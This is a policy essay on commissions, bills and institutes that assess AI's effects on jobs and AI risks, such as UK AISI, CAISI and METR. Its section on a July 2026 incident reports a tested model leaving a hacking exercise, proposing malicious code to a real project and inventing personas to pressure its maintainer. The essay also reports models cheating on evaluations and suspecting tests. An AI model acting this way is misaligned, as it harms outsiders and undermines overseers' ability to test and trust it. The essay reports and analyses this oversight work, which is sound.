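### Help that does not depend on the cause

Some members of Congress have proposed help for workers that would not depend on whether AI caused their job loss. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon under which benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with the usual maximum of 26. Richard Cyert's panel also proposed help regardless of the cause of job loss in 1987.

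The drawback is that 8.5 per cent is very high. Another 1.5 million unemployed people would raise the American rate by less than one percentage point. Longer benefits would therefore protect people in a deep slump but do little about slow hiring. Graduates who have never worked generally cannot claim benefits under existing rules, though Wyden also wants to widen eligibility, which might help some of them.

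Representative Greg Casar of Texas has proposed public jobs, as the automation commission did in 1966. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from his office, describes a tax on large AI companies that would pay for work such as building housing and caring for children and the elderly. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the programme would grow when people needed it, but it would also depend on AI companies still having plenty to tax in a recession. Neither bill has become law.

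### The Raimondo–Ryan commission

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, launched the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce on 11 June 2026. Two Washington think tanks host it, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, usually seen as centre-left. In September the commission (2026) named its 20 other members. They will study how AI affects jobs, skills, benefits and earnings, hold hearings with workers, visit employers, and publish "policy playbooks" over the following year. A final report is due in 2027.

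The 1965 automation commission had two economists among its 14 members, while the new commission has at least five among its 20, including Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Union presidents held three seats in 1965 and hold one now. It belongs to Claude Cummings of the Communications Workers, the union that Joseph Beirne led when he sat on the earlier commission. None of the new members is listed as an executive of a leading AI developer, whereas IBM and Texas Instruments both had seats in the 1960s. The new commission therefore avoids the problem of IBM's Thomas Watson, who excused himself from anything about computers, but it has less inside knowledge of what the technology can do.

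The people producing the evidence overlap heavily with the people judging it. Raimondo runs RAISE US, which she founded with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. Matt Sigelman, a commissioner, is president of the Burning Glass Institute, which published the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs with RAISE US. Brynjolfsson, co-author of the Stanford paper, is also a commissioner, and he and Ryan advise RAISE US, according to PYMNTS. These ties give the commission quick access to payroll data and job advertisements that most researchers cannot see. They also mean that outsiders will have to review the two main American estimates, because commissioners have ties to both.

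Raimondo has also publicly praised a bill that would tax large technology companies to pay for training and support. Sen. Mark Kelly's office quoted her, as head of RAISE US, in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) on 24 September, two weeks after the commission named its members. The commission has not endorsed the bill, but if it later recommends something similar, opponents will say that one of its chairs had made up her mind before the hearings were over.

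Congress paid for the automation commission, while the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce uses its homepage to invite "philanthropic, corporate, and individual investors" to support it. The homepage doesn't list who has done so. Employers and AI companies have a stake in the commission's advice, so a list of donors and amounts would matter more here than for most think-tank projects.

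In March 2026, Senators Warner and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed an official alternative, announced in *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026). Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Economy of the Future Commission* describes the commission's structure. The leaders of the two chambers would choose ten members, six from the majority side, and each leader would have to pick at least one member of a relevant congressional committee. Deputy secretaries from four departments would be nonvoting members. The commission's task would be to agree on legislation.

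Such a body would have two advantages over the private one. Its members could introduce its proposals themselves, as Christian Bataille did with nuclear waste in France, and would have a personal reason to defend them. The deputy secretaries could help it get unpublished figures from their departments, as BLS did for the automation commission, whereas Raimondo and Ryan can only ask. No one in government has to answer a private report.

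But the private commission already exists, while Warner and Rounds have not got past introducing their bill in nearly nine months. In 1964 Johnson took about ten months to get from asking Congress for a commission to having its members confirmed. Congress cannot leave Raimondo and Ryan's seats empty, as the House did with the Office of Technology Assessment's board in 1995, or withhold their budget. They also chose their timetable with elections in mind. Their homepage describes the next year as a chance to influence "presidential platforms", which campaigns for the 2028 election will write in 2027 and 2028.

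The commissioners plan to prepare the country for several possible futures instead of forecasting one. That is sensible when the evidence is this unsettled, but a set of scenarios can be impossible to prove wrong. If they want their work to be checkable in 2035, they will have to say how likely they think each scenario is and what hiring or unemployment figures would show that it had begun.

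## Public bodies that assess AI systems and their risks

The Raimondo–Ryan commission will judge AI by its effects on work. Other bodies assess the harm that AI systems themselves could do, through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. A British and an American institute test AI models, and two international panels of scientists review published research. The US National Security Commission on AI, a temporary commission like the one of 1964–66, reported in 2021 and closed.

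### Institutes that test models

In April 2023 British ministers announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, they turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

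The institute's work changed less than its new name might suggest. In 2026 its staff studied whether models would sabotage safety research and whether chatbots say they are AI when people ask. The staff also publish more than they used to. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 23 posts for 2024 and about 40 for the first ten months of 2026.

AISI can test models before release only because developers let it. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. AISI says Anthropic gave it an early copy of Opus 4.5 in 2025, and its staff ran the model through simulated scenarios to see whether it would misbehave.

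The United States set up its counterpart in the same month as the British institute. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after President Biden issued an order on AI. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025 but kept the institute, and in June his commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff still look for cyber and biological risks. They now also assess foreign models, and the administration expects them to resist foreign rules that it considers a burden on American companies. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024.

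Neither institute needs permission to test a model if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American models.

### Panels that review research

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to commission a scientific review of AI safety. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the staff. About 100 experts contributed to the first full International AI Safety Report, which came out in January 2025. It summarises the evidence and the disagreements without recommending policy, much as British parliamentary briefings do.

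Yoshua Bengio's team finished the 2025 International AI Safety Report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done much better on tests than earlier models, and Bengio added a note about the results. The team has since published shorter updates between the annual reports.

The United Nations General Assembly created a newer panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States one of the two against. Members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and no country may have more than two. Each year they are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits for a meeting of governments. The panel has a firmer legal basis than Bengio's, but governments vote on its members, and the evidence may embarrass some of those governments.

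### The commission that finished

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in the defence act of August 2018. Members of Congress chose 12 of its 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was chairman, and the members included serving executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business. In 1965, Thomas Watson of IBM had stood aside from subjects his company profited from. If all these executives had done the same, Schmidt would have had little help from industry.

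Congress had asked mainly how the United States could stay ahead, so the commissioners wrote more about competition with China than about AI escaping control. They proposed doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but Congress has never approved close to that much.

This commission's influence is easier to show than the Automation Commission's. The commissioners sent Congress recommendations in stages, some with draft legal text, and Congress put several into the defence act it passed on 1 January 2021, two months before their final report. They also wanted large subsidies for American chip factories. Congress approved these in 2022, but a worldwide chip shortage had given Congress another reason to act.

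The commission at first met mostly in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to open its meetings. The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt then funded a private organisation to continue its work.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | National Security Commission on AI |
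|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry | Part of NIST | Summit agreement, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Defence act, 2018 |
| Who pays | British government | US Congress | Mainly British government | UN and voluntary donors | US Congress |
| Who sets the agenda | Staff, within ministers' priorities | Commerce Department and White House | Chair and writers, with advisers whom governments nominate | Members, within the resolution | Congress, then the commissioners |
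| Access to unreleased models | If developers agree | If developers agree | None | None | None |
| Publications | About one post a week | Occasional evaluations and guidance | Annual report and updates | Annual summary | Interim reports; final report in 2021 |
| Changes since 2023 | Renamed in 2025, with more emphasis on security | Renamed in 2025, with more emphasis on industry | Shorter name since 2025 | New in 2025 | Closed in 2021 |

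### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Other staff had been comparing seven AI models on a hacking exercise, in which each model had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated company network. They found that one copy of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone outside the exercise and proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program, which anyone can use and suggest changes to. The model had also invented several people to press the program's volunteer maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

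UK AISI stopped every run within an hour and reviewed all 122. Its *Incident Report* came out a week later, on 4 August. The reviewers found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The reviewers found no evidence of real harm.

UK AISI openly accepted part of the blame. Its staff had left the internet connected and the developers' safety filters off to test the models' full capabilities, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task seem impossible without going beyond its limits. Nobody was watching the exercise live, so the activity, which had begun by 25 July, went unnoticed until general network monitoring happened to pick it up.

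Those admissions left open the main question of whether Mythos 5 had knowingly attacked a real person. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the question for AISI by replaying the incident.

On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to respond to its commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person.

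After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

An office that only reviews published work could not have found any of this. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had no laboratories and depended on other people's experiments, and no one had published a study of this behaviour by July 2026. AISI also had the models' unedited written reasoning and could run the models with the safety filters off. However, a reviewing office would not have let the model act on the internet.

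### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic's first statement, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) on 4 August, was mostly about testing. The company said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) examined the British incident alongside three others, in which the company's models had broken into real systems because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test. Anthropic said failures in security controls and in the models' behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some outside hacking tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

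Soon afterwards Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this had never happened before. The pause in outside tests may explain it, since AISI had just shown that its own containment was poor. But a developer annoyed by the publicity could have done the same, and no law would have stopped it. Cooperation continued, and AISI included Mythos 5.1 in its autumn experiments with the filters off, but it had lost the chance to find problems before customers had the model.

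AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October, after discussing their findings with each other. A few researchers on each side had read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the model's behaviour as concerning and examined what it revealed about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as people intend. Eleven weeks earlier, the company had talked mainly about how people test models. Each organisation had accepted part of the blame, which gives their findings some credibility, since AISI had some interest in blaming the model and Anthropic in blaming the test. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

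The two organisations' numbers agree less well. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's own simulations Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, down from roughly 80. The tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so both results may be right, but they give very different impressions of how safe the new model is.

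AISI also cannot be sure that newer models behave better. In 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that its behaviour might be under test, and Anthropic's later models did this much more often. The later models may have behaved well because they suspected a test.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR works by agreement with AI companies, as AISI does, but without government backing. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in the first half of 2026, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented.

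METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

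METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

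Readers can check very little of what these assessments report. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had secured the right to say when the company had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

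Anthropic explained that the redacted material could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research would spread what METR was worried about. But it would also justify withholding almost anything a company wanted to keep from competitors. The redactions matter more here because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so a third group might have read it differently.

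An earlier METR review, from October, had stricter terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) nevertheless reported no redactions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had seen only one internal report, which left much less to remove. An evaluator with more access bases more of its argument on material the company may want to keep secret.

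Access to the private version revealed information the public would otherwise have missed. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included the caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers only the more reassuring part of an uncertain estimate.

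In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that METR's review had some effect, though Anthropic may have been about to say so anyway.

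METR is also investigating the three earlier incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Under their agreement, Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information, but the first term is only eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to extend it.

Most public bodies that assess AI systems have little power over developers. AISI and CAISI can't require a developer to hand over a model or to let them publish their findings. OTA at least had a legal right to information from federal agencies. The main exception is the European Commission's AI Office, which is a regulator. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

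### Proposals and objections

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators working inside their offices. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

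The waiting period would be just long enough for the kind of work described above. METR spent 78 days at Anthropic, and AISI published its full investigation 87 days after the July alert. Unless the evaluators started before the model was finished, a government would have little time left to read the results and decide what to do.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to control. Sacks has a point about who can afford them. A company with billions in revenue can easily house a team of evaluators and leave a model idle for two months, while a new competitor might not survive the delay. Anthropic also benefits from looking like the responsible firm.

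But the plan would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, an odd request from a company that only wanted to hold back competitors. The heads of its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies build, would meet part of the objection. METR's experience raises a more practical worry about who would decide what resident evaluators may publish. If the company could still remove most of their evidence, compulsory access would inform the government but not anyone trying to check the government's decisions.

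In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), who advised Raimondo at the Commerce Department, calls on Congress to appoint a commission. She would introduce resident reviewers and a government safety review immediately, and give the commission six months to produce its first report on how to regulate. Its members would include the leaders of congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. They would answer four questions: what the government can do and what it still has to build, what developers and their customers are responsible for, how companies, agencies and allies should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent, above all with China. Baird points out that CAISI's parent agency writes voluntary standards and does not regulate.

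Baird's precedents are the commissions that Congress set up after the Cold War and after the attacks of September 2001, but they support her less than she suggests. The first recommended in 1996 that the intelligence agencies pay more attention to terrorism. But the political scientist Amy Zegart later found that the agencies had fully adopted only about a tenth of the intelligence reforms that a dozen studies, including this one, proposed before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission led to a major law but took 20 months to report. The plan produced within six months came from a private task force of the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran.

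The foundation's task force is therefore the better model for speed, and the official commission for getting a law passed. Baird hoped that a new Congress could act on AI by spring 2027. Congress had created no such commission by early December, and the Automation Commission waited almost six months for its members.

Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that month. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. A task force inside the executive branch can start work at once and see secret information, and its leader could probably get an AI company's attention faster than any commission. But the intelligence agencies keep most of their findings secret and their director answers to the president, so Congress would depend on the executive branch for advice, as it did before OTA. Baird, writing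 almost three weeks after the announcement, still thought Congress needed a commission.

### Does anyone score their forecasts?

None of the five public bodies appears to publish forecasts with dates and probabilities and then check them, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its job projections. The National Security Commission on AI warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. Nobody can judge that warning before 2031, and if China is still behind then, the commissioners can say the trends changed. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, mainly describes how far experts disagree.

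AISI comes closest, because it repeats some of its measurements. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete without help, which has been doubling every few months. In 2026 it reported that the newest models had exceeded its previous trends, so forecasts based on those trends would have been too low. It also measures how far models with published weights lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven by July 2026. A forecast that the gap would stay constant would have been off by about two and a half months, using the middle of each range. AISI could learn whether its experts predict better than this simple method just by recording its own estimate for the following year alongside the simple one.

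Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's figures could put AI systems that fully automate their own improvement less than a year away. METR had estimated only the present pace, and so far no public body has offered a date for such systems.

UK AISI left the internet connected during its hacking exercises, which relied on an important forecast that it never recorded as one: that models would use the connection to download tools and not to attack strangers. This was a reasonable expectation for earlier models. On 21 July 2026, it published a finding that models had cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations. The exercise was still running with an open connection four days later, when Mythos 5 began its attack. UK AISI conceded that it had not revisited its judgment quickly enough.
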